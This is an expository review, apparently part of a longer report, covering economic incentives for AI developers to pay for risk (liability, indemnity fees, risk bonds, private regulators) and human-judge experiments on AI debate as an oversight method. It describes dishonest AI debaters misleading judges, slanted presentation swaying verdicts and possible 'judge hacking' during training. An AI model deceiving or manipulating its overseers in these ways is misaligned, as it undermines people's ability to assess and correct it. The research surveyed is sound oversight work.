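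Using one model as both predictor and adversary creates a further difficulty, because both may make the same errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes ten language-model traders that each start with $100 and bet on 50 questions, keeping their winnings as they go. If each were independently wrong 44% of the time, all ten would agree on about one question in 300. Instead, they were often all right or all wrong, and they failed together on the hard questions. The title attributes this to preference optimisation, which is training on the outputs that people prefer. By the usual formula, ten forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 carry about as much information as two independent ones. In market-making, if the adversary shares the predictor's blind spots, it won't produce the argument that should have changed the prediction, and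 the prediction will stay at the wrong answer.

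## Economic models of what makes a developer pay for risk

Whether a developer acts on a convincing warning about its model depends largely on how much of the possible damage it would have to pay for. For several reasons, we can expect it to pay for too little.

### Why a company buys too little safety

Suppose a company worth $100 billion plans to release a model that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $2 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion. A safeguard that costs $0.5 billion would halve the risk, saving society $1 billion in expectation, so it is worth buying. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is a thousandth of $100 billion, or $0.1 billion. The safeguard would save the company only $0.05 billion, a tenth of what it costs.

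Lawyers call a firm *judgment-proof* when it can't pay the full damages it owes. Tougher courts wouldn't help in this example, because the company already stands to lose everything. The company would have to be worth $1 trillion before the safeguard paid for itself. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, compares possible AI disasters with Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds little evidence that the major AI developers are judgment-proof in the traditional sense, and gives more weight to other distortions. Both can be right, since a company that could pay for damage on the scale of Katrina might be unable to pay for damage on the scale of the pandemic.

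Racing can discourage caution even when companies pay for all their own accidents. Imagine two companies competing for a market worth $20 billion. Precautions cost $1 billion, and a company that skips them expects to lose $3 billion from accidents. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning the market. If only one skips the precautions, its head start gives it an 80% chance.

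| | Rival is careful | Rival skips precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | $9 billion | $3 billion |
| Company skips precautions | $13 billion | $7 billion |

A company expects to earn $4 billion more by skipping the precautions, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip them and expect $7 billion each, although each could expect $9 billion if both took them.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises several models of this race. In one, by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms choose how fast to advance while facing a shared risk of disaster. They can keep racing forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold back. The result for high risks is mildly reassuring, but it applies only to firms that recognise how high the risk is.

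Trout adds several reasons unrelated to bankruptcy. Safety research has large upfront costs, and rivals can copy the results. If a $50 million project would save each of five developers $20 million, it is worth $100 million to the industry, but no single developer will pay for it. One company's disaster could also damage the whole industry's reputation, as the Three Mile Island accident damaged nuclear power's, and the company that causes it bears only part of that loss. Companies may expect a government bailout. Founders may also be overconfident, and in a young industry those who go ahead with a risky project tend to be those who most underestimate the risk.

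The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that a company can lose its users' trust through a risky release, which may give it a stronger reason to invest in safety than short-term competition alone would imply. The report also says that direct studies of safety spending in the AI market were lacking, so these arguments rest mostly on theory and evidence from other industries.

### When competition helps

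Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, describes a market in which competition pushes some companies to spend more on safety. The model covers everyday accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. One provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, and they act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training data to collect.
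2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety data to add for its own version.
4. The firms decide how much to sell, which determines prices.

A firm's cost per unit sold is

c = a + b/N^β, where N = k + (n + 1)^ρ.

Here k is the number of data points the firm collects, n is the number the provider collects, and N is the effective total. The constant a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, b is the size of the accident costs that training can reduce, and β measures how fast data reduces them. The provider's data is less relevant to any particular firm, so ρ, between 0 and 1, discounts it. If ρ = 0.5, then 9,999 points from the provider are worth 100 of the firm's own. If β = 0.5, going from 100 effective points to 400 halves the reducible accident cost, and halving it again takes 1,600.

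A firm that reduces its accident costs can take sales from its rivals. Those sales add to the firm's profit but come mostly at its rivals' expense, so each firm spends more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. With five firms selling close substitutes (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β = 0.5, the formulas imply that each firm targets about 2.4 times the effective data that would maximise joint profit.

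Adding competitors doesn't always make products safer, because it also lowers each firm's profits and so gives each firm less reason to invest. In the same example, each firm aims for about a quarter less data when there are five firms than when there are two.

The provider collects too little data for a different reason. It pays for the data before it bargains over fees, and then receives only part of the benefit. With flat subscription fees, half the bargaining power and ρ = 0.5, it collects a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry, as long as the firms still add their own. In that case the firms make up the difference, which wastes money but doesn't make the product less safe. If the firms add nothing, the provider's shortfall can make the product less safe. Together the firms would be willing to pay the provider to collect more, but each negotiates only its own fee.

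In the main model, only the downstream firms pay for accidents. If a regulator transfers part of this liability to the provider, safety spending doesn't change, because the provider raises its fees to cover the cost. Adding new liability means everyone saves more by preventing accidents, but it also makes the product less profitable. If training can't remove most of the added cost, total safety spending may fall.

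Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and the result doesn't apply to them. In the model, accident costs grow in proportion to sales, shrink smoothly as data accumulates, and always fall on a firm that can pay them. None of these conditions holds for a $2 trillion disaster. Trout's general framework separates small risks from catastrophic ones in a similar way. Market forces already supplement the law for small risks and for products that hurt their own buyers, so the larger gap is in catastrophes that hurt other people.

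### Charging for the risk in advance

A government can get around the limit on what a company can pay by charging it before anything happens. Under a scheme Trout proposed in 2024, developers would have to pay a fee for each training run that uses more than a certain amount of computing power, and the government would cover the damages from a disaster. An agency would estimate the harm from each kind of disaster, and the Bayesian Truth Serum survey described earlier would supply the probabilities.

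For the $100 billion company, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $2 billion without the safeguard and $1 billion with it. The company would spend $0.5 billion on the safeguard to save $1 billion in fees. Because the incentive comes from the fee, it works even for risks so large that the government couldn't compensate the victims.

But the fee has to fall when the company becomes safer. Trout criticises the American programme for nuclear plants, which set each plant's fee in proportion to its maximum power output, so an operator couldn't reduce the fee by running the plant more carefully. Yet he recommends that the AI fee depend on computing power, and his sample survey question is how likely a disaster is from a model trained with a given amount of it. If this were the only question, developers could lower their fees by training smaller models but not by making their models safer.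 Asking about each developer separately would solve this, provided that the outside experts knew what safeguards each developer had.

Trout would spend some of the revenue on safety research that no developer wants to fund alone. Under *quadratic financing*, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its private contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the project gets (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million, the government adds nothing. The rule favours research that many developers expect to use, but it also gives a single developer a reason to split its contribution and pose as several.

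The scheme would fail if the experts had no real basis for their estimates. For a $2 trillion disaster, the fee would be $200 million if they estimated the risk at 1 in 10,000, and $20 billion if they estimated it at 1 in 100. The smaller fee is less than the safeguard costs, and the larger one might end the project.

### Selling the risk to investors

AI risk bonds would let financial markets price the risk a developer creates. They are modelled on catastrophe bonds, which insurers have used since the 1990s to pass on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes. A developer would sell a bond tied to a specific bad outcome, and the investors' money would go into escrow. The money would go to the victims if the outcome occurred, and otherwise back to the investors with interest. Accredited auditors would rate the developer's risk management, and investors would demand more interest from developers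 they considered dangerous.

The incentive comes from the interest on the bond, and it is small for rare disasters. If safe investments pay 4% and investors care only about their average return, they would want about $104 million in extra interest on a one-year, $100 billion bond to cover a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing everything. If the safeguard halved that chance, they would want $52 million. The developer would therefore save another $0.05 billion, for a total of $0.1 billion, which is only a fifth of the safeguard's price. Cautious investors would demand more interest for the risk, which would increase the saving. Even so, the bond makes the developer pay only for the risk to the money in escrow, and the other $1.9 trillion of harm doesn't affect the interest.

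The developer would also define the bad outcome. Supporters argue that no regulator could list every way an AI system might go wrong. Investors lose their money when the defined outcome occurs, so they should prefer a definition so narrow that it almost never does. The economic model behind the proposal implies the same thing, since the interest rate falls as the threshold for a payout becomes more extreme. The supporters' claim that investors would charge more for weak or vague definitions therefore seems wrong for weak ones. A government could set a minimum standard for these definitions, but it would then be doing much of the judging itself.

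In that model, a developer also pays less interest if investors become more certain about how its system will behave, as long as they expect the system to do better than the payout threshold. The developer therefore gains from disclosures that reduce uncertainty without changing the outcome investors expect. But disclosing a dangerous flaw would make investors more pessimistic, so a developer that discovers one still saves money by keeping it secret.

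Since developers would pay the auditors, they might also shop for a favourable rating. Proposed remedies include having a neutral body assign auditors in rotation and banning them from selling advice to the companies they rate.

### Making rivals pay

If a disaster costs more than the responsible company can pay, Friedman would require the other frontier developers to cover the rest, each in proportion to its own riskiness. A formula would estimate riskiness from measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. American regulators already charge banks for deposit insurance in a similar way.

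With five companies worth $100 billion each, the victims of the $2 trillion disaster could collect up to $500 billion instead of $100 billion. Each of the four rivals could also lose everything if the disaster happened, so the safeguard would save each of them about $0.05 billion too. The five together would save $0.25 billion, half of what the safeguard costs. Ten such companies would together save as much as it costs, but they would still have to agree on how to split the cost.

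The proposal is meant to produce that agreement. Friedman expects developers to watch one another, commit to common safety practices and share tools for keeping models under control, because a rival's accident would cost them money. He notes in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* that many large American law firms already own mutual insurers together, even though they compete for clients. He suggests an explicit exemption from antitrust law so that developers can cooperate on safety without fear of prosecution.

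Making rivals pay for part of a company's damage could create moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else shares the bill. Friedman's simplest answer is to make rivals pay only after the responsible company has used up everything it has, so that it has as much to lose as before. But he worries that letting a company fail could set back important safety work or put its technology in worse hands, so he considers exceptions. Each exception would bring back some of the moral hazard, and executives might come to expect one. He also points out that limited wealth already creates moral hazard, because victims bear the damage a company can't pay for. If rivals bore that cost instead, they would at least have a reason to object to the risks.

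The formula is a weaker part of the design. Computing power and revenue measure a company's size, so a careful company would pay as much towards a rival's disaster as a careless one of the same size. Peer monitoring would also require rivals to inspect one another's unreleased models, which they have strong commercial reasons to prevent. As Friedman acknowledges, the design would not matter if courts rarely held AI companies liable, because rivals would then have nothing left over to pay.

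### Licensed private regulators

Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2019 that governments create a market for preventing harm from AI, whereas courts and bondholders act after harm has happened. The government would set safety targets and license private regulators, and every AI company would have to hire one. Clark and Hadfield hoped that competition among the regulators would produce better and cheaper ways of testing AI systems than a government agency would develop.

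The regulators need a reason to look hard for problems, and *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares two ways for a government to pay them. A *bounty* pays a regulator only for catching unsafe companies. With a *vigilant* payment, the government pays every regulator but takes the money back from those that missed unsafe behaviour they should have found.

In their model each regulator first decides whether to be thorough, which costs 1 unit, or lax, which costs nothing. A thorough regulator has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, and a lax one has no chance. The companies see this choice and then decide how to behave. They may always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when their regulator is thorough. Skipping precautions lets a company move 1.5 times as fast but carries a 60% risk of disaster, and a company that is caught has to slow down. With a government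 payment of 1.2 units, the regulator earns:

| What the companies do | Bounty, thorough | Bounty, lax | Vigilant, thorough | Vigilant, lax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row shows why bounties fail. When a regulator becomes thorough, the companies become safe, so it catches nobody and loses the unit it spent, and they become unsafe again once it is lax. A larger bounty doesn't help. With a bounty of 3 units, a thorough regulator would earn 0.8 from companies that were always unsafe, but lose 1 with companies that respond to it. The vigilant payment, by contrast, rewards the regulator for deterring them.

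Bova and colleagues then simulate 50 regulators and 50 companies that tend to copy their more successful peers and occasionally try something new. Under bounties, the regulators end up lax and the companies behave as if there were no regulators. Under vigilant payments, many regulators stay thorough in the cases that matter most, where careful development would be better for society but companies would otherwise race. The top row of the table suggests why others don't. If companies become safe out of habit, a lax regulator earns 1.2 and a thorough one only 0.2, so regulators stop checking and unsafe behaviour returns.

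If the government always finds out when a regulator has missed something, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of being thorough, which is 1 unit here. If it finds out only a quarter of the time, a lax regulator facing companies that respond to it keeps its payment three times in four, so the payment has to exceed 4 units. A government that could never detect the misses could not tell thorough regulators from lax ones. Bova and colleagues therefore insist that the government keep its own capacity to monitor AI companies.

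Bova and colleagues also compare the market with a government regulator that has the same 60% detection rate and is always thorough. The government regulator is better at stopping dangerous behaviour, but it also slows companies down when the risks are low enough that society would prefer speed. Private regulators tend to give up in those cases because they can't earn their payments. This advantage of the market looks less important for catastrophes, since they find that slowing companies unnecessarily stops being an important concern when the harm to outsiders is large, for example 20% of the benefit of having the technology as soon as possible.

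### Thin data, capture and correlated failures

All these schemes need a numerical estimate of the risk, which past losses can't provide. An insurer would need about 3,000 company-years without a disaster to be 95% confident, from that record alone, that a typical developer's yearly chance of one is below 1 in 1,000. Ten developers would take 300 years to accumulate that record, and their models change every few months.

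Trout's main reply is that insurers have priced risks from cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism. He also notes that market estimates can change with new information, which legislators are slow to act on. The estimates don't have to be very accurate. If experts in the indemnity scheme put the risk at half its true level both with and without the safeguard, buying the safeguard would still reduce the fee by its full price of $0.5 billion. Missing the safeguard's effect is worse than misjudging the overall level of risk, so detailed inspections can do more good than a better estimate of the probability of disaster.

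Inspectors can be captured, meaning that they come to serve the interests of the companies they judge. Bova and colleagues expect AI companies to pay more to regulators that they think will evaluate them favourably, and say that a large enough prize for being first could outweigh anything the government offers. Clark and Hadfield had pointed to the credit rating agencies that failed to notice growing risks before the 2007–8 financial crisis. Bova and colleagues suggest that a company would find it harder to corrupt many private regulators than a single public one, though they don't model this. But a company that can choose its regulator needs to find only one that is lenient. Assigning regulators at random, as with the bond auditors, would remove that choice, but the regulators would no longer compete for customers.

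Insurers have a mixed record of reducing risk. Trout cites cases where they enforced safety codes and funded research, and others where they underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged policyholders to hide information. He concludes that governments should require the major developers to insure against catastrophes and encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its members. A single insurer wouldn't need to cut prices to win business, and in a mutual each member would have a stake in the others' safety. The mutual could still underestimate the risks if all its members did. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which he says did not fund the research.

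Correlated failures are harder to insure against, because insurance depends on losses happening independently. Take an insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a $100 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $1 billion and will almost never have to pay more than $2 billion. Now suppose all the customers use the same AI model, and a single flaw would make them all fail together. The expected loss is still $1 billion, but the insurer now has a 1% chance of losing $100 billion, and $2 billion in reserves would cover only 2% of that.

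Shared liability is especially vulnerable to this problem, since a disaster that reduced confidence in AI would also reduce the value of every company that was supposed to pay. A bond avoids the problem because the money is already in escrow, but no developer could raise $2 trillion that way. An indemnity fee doesn't depend on anyone's ability to pay after the disaster, so it could still deter a developer from taking the risk, although the victims would receive only what the government could afford.

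## Experiments with human judges

Fees, bonds and licences for AI all depend on an estimate of the risk, usually made by someone who knows less than the developer. Debate should help by letting that person hear two opposing experts. But the theory mostly covers judges who can check one small step without error, and it doesn't establish how often real people pick the right side after hearing both.

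Debate is hard to test with human judges because experimenters must know the answers to score the judges, but debate matters most for questions whose answers nobody can check.

### Hiding the evidence from the judge

In most experiments, the debaters read a text that the judge can't see. The text usually comes from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them old science fiction stories. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but that everyone got right with unlimited time. Two debaters read the whole story and argue for different answers. The judge sees the two answers, the arguments and any short passages the debaters quote, which the software marks as genuine.

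Because the stories are fiction, the judge can rarely work out the answer from general knowledge. In 91% of these debates, the judge's opening estimate was between 45% and 55%. Anything the judge learns about the answer must therefore come from the debaters, one of whom is trying to mislead.

The design therefore tests whether an opponent helps a judge recover facts that someone wants to hide. Any of the judges could have answered the question by spending an afternoon reading the story, so the design doesn't test whether a judge can follow reasoning beyond their own ability. A regulator asking whether a model would sabotage research has no comparable text that contains the answer.

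Verified quotes also matter because without them, a dishonest debater could make up another plot in which their answer is right, as Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) point out in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Log files and test results could provide the same check in a dispute about an AI system, but only on what the system has already done.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is correct half the time. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which a model has learned to sound right instead of being right. It's a demanding test of the judge, but debate can beat it easily because real advisers aren't normally wrong half the time. Debate is also compared with what judges would have answered on their own.

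In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested one-turn and then two-turn debates. Neither helped people answer the QuALITY questions, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

### Better debaters, longer debates

Michael and colleagues tested debate under more favorable conditions. Their 19 participants served as both debaters and judges, and included 12 students from New York University's debating team and six members of the research team. Each debater could write 750 characters a turn, of which 250 could be quotation, so a round revealed at most about 1.8% of the story. After each round the judge could ask questions, state a probability for each answer, and either stop or continue for a small penalty.

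A judge who continued t times and finished with a probability p on the right answer scored

S = log₂ p − 0.05t.

This is the logarithmic score from forecasting, with a penalty for time, so judges did best by reporting what they believed. A judge who requested two more rounds and ended 90% sure would score −0.25 if right and −3.42 if wrong. The points counted only towards a leaderboard, since everyone received an hourly wage.

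Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancies. Judges in consultancies scored −1.24 on average, worse than the −1 they could have got by answering "50%" and stopping immediately. Judges in debates averaged −0.89, so they gained something from listening.

The mistakes help to explain the gap. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, and in 52% of all mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, an opponent can supply that evidence. In 46% of the mistaken debate verdicts, the honest debater had overlooked something useful in the story, and in 25% the judge had stopped after a single round, before the honest debater could answer the opening lies. More practice or a minimum number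 of rounds might prevent many of these errors.

When GPT-4 argued in place of humans, debate had no advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, a difference that could easily be due to chance. As a consultant, GPT-4 was poor at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. It was also a poor debater. In its debates, 35% of the material it quoted had already appeared in the debate, compared with 3% for human debaters.

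Replacing GPT-4 with skilled people thus raised accuracy in debates and lowered it in consultancies. Debate's supporters hope for this pattern as AI systems become more persuasive, though the data can't firmly separate the AI results from either of the human ones. Michael and colleagues also started the consultancies months after they started the debates, with a somewhat different group of people.

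Khan and colleagues improved the AI debaters by having GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and using a model to pick the one that seemed most likely to persuade a judge. They recruited 30 human judges and kept 21 after a test phase, selecting them for agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations rather than for right answers. Each debate ran for three rounds and at most 900 words.

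With only the question and the two answers, people were right 60% of the time. Consultancy raised this to 78% and debate to 88%. Debate beat consultancy whether the judge only read a finished transcript or could ask questions between rounds. To the researchers' surprise, being able to ask questions didn't make debate judges any more accurate, apparently because they didn't know what to ask.

Judges were more accurate when they were more confident. In the debates without questions from the judge, discarding verdicts below 75% confidence left verdicts on 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. A supervisor could then check the other 35% more closely. The most common cause of a wrong verdict was again a weak case from the honest side, usually because it had chosen poor quotes.

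Michael and colleagues found no benefit from AI debaters, while Khan and colleagues found a clear benefit using the same kind of story. The most likely reason is that Khan and colleagues had stronger debaters, although the studies also differed in their judges, the length of the debates and the rules for stopping. Both teams used models trained to be helpful and honest. A model that had learned to deceive might argue much better for the wrong answer.

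### When judges already have an opinion

Michael and colleagues used obscure science fiction stories, and they listed as a gap in their study that people don't hold strong views about such plots, as they do about AI companies. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) instead tested judges on Covid-19, a subject on which people had many opinions and scientific papers could settle the answers.

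They surveyed 650 people and selected 34 with mainstream views of the pandemic and 34 sceptics. Each judged a series of claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones, from a set of 121. Participants answered true or false, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and answered again. The AI advisers had reference sources to cite. This is the change in accuracy over 448 debates and 448 consultancies:

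| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

For mainstream judges, the final gap between debate and consultancy is about 15 points, half of it because consultancy made them less accurate. Consultants arguing for a false answer persuaded 60% of the mainstream judges who had started out right to change their minds, compared with 39% of the sceptics. Mainstream judges went from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of consultancy sessions.

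Sceptics ended 4.7 points higher with debate than with consultancy. This gap isn't statistically significant, although the abstract presents it as a benefit of debate. Part of it comes from the sceptics in the debate sessions starting 2.7 points higher. Sceptics gained 7 points from debate and 5 from consultancy.

Sceptics also began with almost the same accuracy as mainstream judges on these claims, despite their general outlook, so the experiment is better evidence about people who distrust official science than about people who are wrong. Each participant judged several claims, and one debate may have influenced how they approached the next.

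Judges gave more accurate probabilities after debate than after consultancy, but even after debate they did only slightly better than if they had answered 50% every time. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), so lower is better. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and a considerably worse 0.335 after consultancy.

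### Starting from a false belief

In a paper from October 2026, Carro and colleagues looked for judges who actually held false beliefs. They chose ten technical topics that most people know little about, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion, quantum computers, exoplanets and mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). For each topic they wrote a true general statement and a false one, then ten narrower pairs that followed from these. For example, someone who thinks that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft should also tend to think that the United States only funded research into supersonic travel in the 1970s, when it actually banned supersonic passenger flights.

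About 690 people took part through the recruitment site Prolific, and the analysis used 507 responses. Participants first chose a general statement, which divided them into roughly equal groups with true and false beliefs. They then chose between two narrower statements, read or took part in a three-round session, and chose again. Each person judged only one debate or consultancy. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated in turns of at most 100 words and had no hidden text to quote.

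| Session | Judges | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, all | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, began with true general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, began with false general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Consultancy, all | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The overall gain from debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correcting for the number of tests), but neither belief group's gain is significant on its own.

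Part of the gain could have come from confusion, because the judges began below 50%. If all of them had guessed at random, accuracy would still have risen by almost nine points. But the changes don't look random. Nineteen judges went from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. If those 23 had changed their minds regardless of who was right, the split would have been about 14 to nine.

The evidence that debate works better than consultancy is weaker. After debate, 53 of 92 judges were right, compared with 39 of 80 after consultancy, a difference that chance would produce about one time in four. The changes in accuracy favour debate more clearly, with a rise of 16 percentage points after debate and a fall of 2.5 after consultancy, but the debate group started ten points lower and had more room to improve. Consultancy raised judges' average confidence from 57% to 73% without making their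 answers more accurate.

Even taken at face value, 57.6% accuracy on a choice between two options is a weak signal. With 92 judges, the margin of error runs from about 47% to 68%, so people who had read the debate may have done no better than guessing. If 10% of models are dangerous and a judge is right 57.6% of the time about both safe and dangerous ones, a verdict of "safe" lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 7.6%. At the 88% accuracy that Khan and colleagues measured, it would lower that chance to 1.5%.

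A supervisor could improve accuracy by using only the confident verdicts. Across the ordinary debates and those from the group sessions, judges were right 61.3% of the time overall and 75% of the time when they were at least 85% confident. However, only 28% of the verdicts reached that level of confidence.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a correction carried over to related questions. For instance, after a debate about the American ban on supersonic flights, they asked whether an accident in 2000 had involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Of the 89 people in this group, 50.6% answered the first question correctly before the debate and 58.4% answered the related one correctly afterwards. The second figure isn't significantly better than chance. Carro and colleagues still suggest that the benefit transfers, because final accuracy was almost the same as in the main debate group.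 But the uncertainty on that comparison runs from 13 points worse to 15 points better, so it is compatible with a large transfer or with none.

A further weakness is that the researchers wrote the statements themselves and no subject experts checked them. The questions also test knowledge of facts rather than long reasoning. The judges had less of this knowledge than Opus 4.5, but a few minutes with a search engine would have closed the gap. The researchers told participants not to use one.

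### The same debates with models as judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to language models that were weaker than the debaters, collecting more than 75,000 decisions across all their model experiments. The results for some of the models, without any attempt to influence their starting beliefs, were mixed:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
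| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a small open model, are statistically clear. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell in consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

Most of the models ended far above the human judges' 57.6%, even though the paper's title contrasts people who correct themselves with models that don't. The models probably knew the facts from their training data, so a debate could do little to improve their answers and could make them worse. Rahman and colleagues likewise found that models told to imitate their participants reached 78.5% after debate, compared with 70.1% for the participants.

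Carro and colleagues instructed the models to hold a true or a false belief about each topic, so that they would have something to correct. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4 became more accurate when it had the true belief (91.4% to 93.4%) and less accurate when it had the false one (13.1% to 8.1%). Gemini 2.5 Pro became more accurate with a false belief (3.5% to 20.2%). These results are hard to interpret because the instructions asked each model both to answer from its assigned point of view and to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough. A model that kept its answer may simply have been following the first instruction.

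### Slanted presentation

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study from Brown University, tested whether the way an argument is presented can pull a judge away from the evidence, as prior beliefs can. In the study, 369 people each judged one AI-written debate about who was guilty in a detective story. Some debates were ordinary, and in others one side presented its case in a slanted way. The slanted side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes accused an innocent suspect.

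Slanting moved verdicts towards the slanted side by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. It would therefore raise a side's chance of winning from 50% to about 59%, whether that side was right or wrong. The study was too small to establish that any single form of slant worked.

Liu and colleagues kept only slanted debates that had already swayed at least one model judge, so the average slanted argument would probably have a smaller effect. But a debater trained to win would also keep whatever had worked on earlier judges, so this selection reasonably imitates the danger. The researchers told the models to slant their arguments, so the study doesn't show that models would learn to do this by themselves.

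About 30% of participants could identify which side had used the slant, and they were less likely than the others to choose that side (48% against 63%). Noticing the slant may protect judges from it. Alternatively, people who disliked an argument for other reasons may have been more inclined to call it slanted, since they answered the question about slant after giving their verdict.

Speaking order was associated with an even larger difference. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the first speaker may have had the easier case. Running every debate in both orders would be an easy way to settle this.

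Overall, these judges were right only about half the time, even though, like the judges in the science fiction experiments, they hadn't read the story. Here the debaters had no tool for verifying quotes, and the wrong answer was the innocent suspect whom earlier readers had most often thought guilty. Debate helps a judge who lacks facts only if the debaters can produce those facts and the judge can see that they settle the question. Among participants who explained their verdict, those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. A checklist might therefore help judges, though Liu and colleagues didn't test one.

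### Would a jury do better?

In 2026, Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata made a theoretical case for replacing a single judge with several whose weaknesses differ. As Carro and colleagues summarise the argument, a judge's systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win, and a diverse jury may limit the damage.

A majority vote of several judges can be harder to manipulate than a single judge. Suppose a dishonest debater can steer the argument towards any of ten claims, and a given judge would misjudge each of them with a probability of 20%. Against one judge, the debater has an 89% chance of finding at least one claim that works. Against a majority vote of three judges with independent errors, the chance is 67%, and against fifteen it is 4%. If all fifteen make the same mistakes, the chance is 89% again, so adding judges helps only if their errors differ.

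A jury also needs members who are right more often than not. Carro and colleagues measured an accuracy of 57.6%, at which a majority of three independent judges would be right 61% of the time, and it would take more than a hundred judges to reach 95%. The judges who began with a false belief were right only 44.4% of the time after the debate, so a majority of three such judges would be right less often than one of them alone.

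Carro and colleagues simulated group voting. They sorted 216 people who had judged debates separately into 72 groups of three, with everyone in a group having read the same debate, and calculated how each group would have voted. By simple majority, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence gave 45.8% before and 65.3% after, the highest accuracy for any arrangement of human judges in the study. Accuracy rose equally under both methods, and their results after the debate differed in only two of the 72 groups, so this is weak evidence for weighting by confidence.

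The jury's makeup affected accuracy more than its voting method did. With weighted votes, groups in which most members initially held the true belief were right 86.1% of the time, while groups in which most initially held the false one were right 44.4% of the time. At that rate, a debater defending a misconception that most of the public shares would win more often than not.

Discussion did not improve the judges' accuracy. In live groups, two to four people discussed the debate for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read the debate and was 62.2% after the discussion, while their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. In another condition, each person deliberated with two language models, one arguing for each statement, and accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

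Experiments with panels of language models gave the jury theory some support. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, each with an assigned belief, deliberated, their accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In panels of seven that mixed different models and simulated backgrounds, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. Because the models and the backgrounds changed together, we can't tell which kind of diversity mattered. Judges in the uniform panels tended to drop a minority opinion whether or not it was right. Requiring a unanimous verdict made panels of three less accurate, and going from three judges to seven did not reliably improve accuracy.

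None of these experiments tests a jury against an opponent trying to beat it. The debaters argued for fixed statements and never saw the judges' beliefs, so the results show how juries do on average. Voudouris and colleagues' argument is about the worst case, in which the debater looks for the claim the jury is most likely to get wrong. This is also the case that matters if judge hacking appears during training.

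### Why the studies disagree

The table collects the results with human judges. "Before" is the judges' accuracy without help, or roughly 50% for questions about a story they hadn't read.

| Study | Material | Before | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, 2022 | Reading questions, one or two turns | – | – | No improvement |
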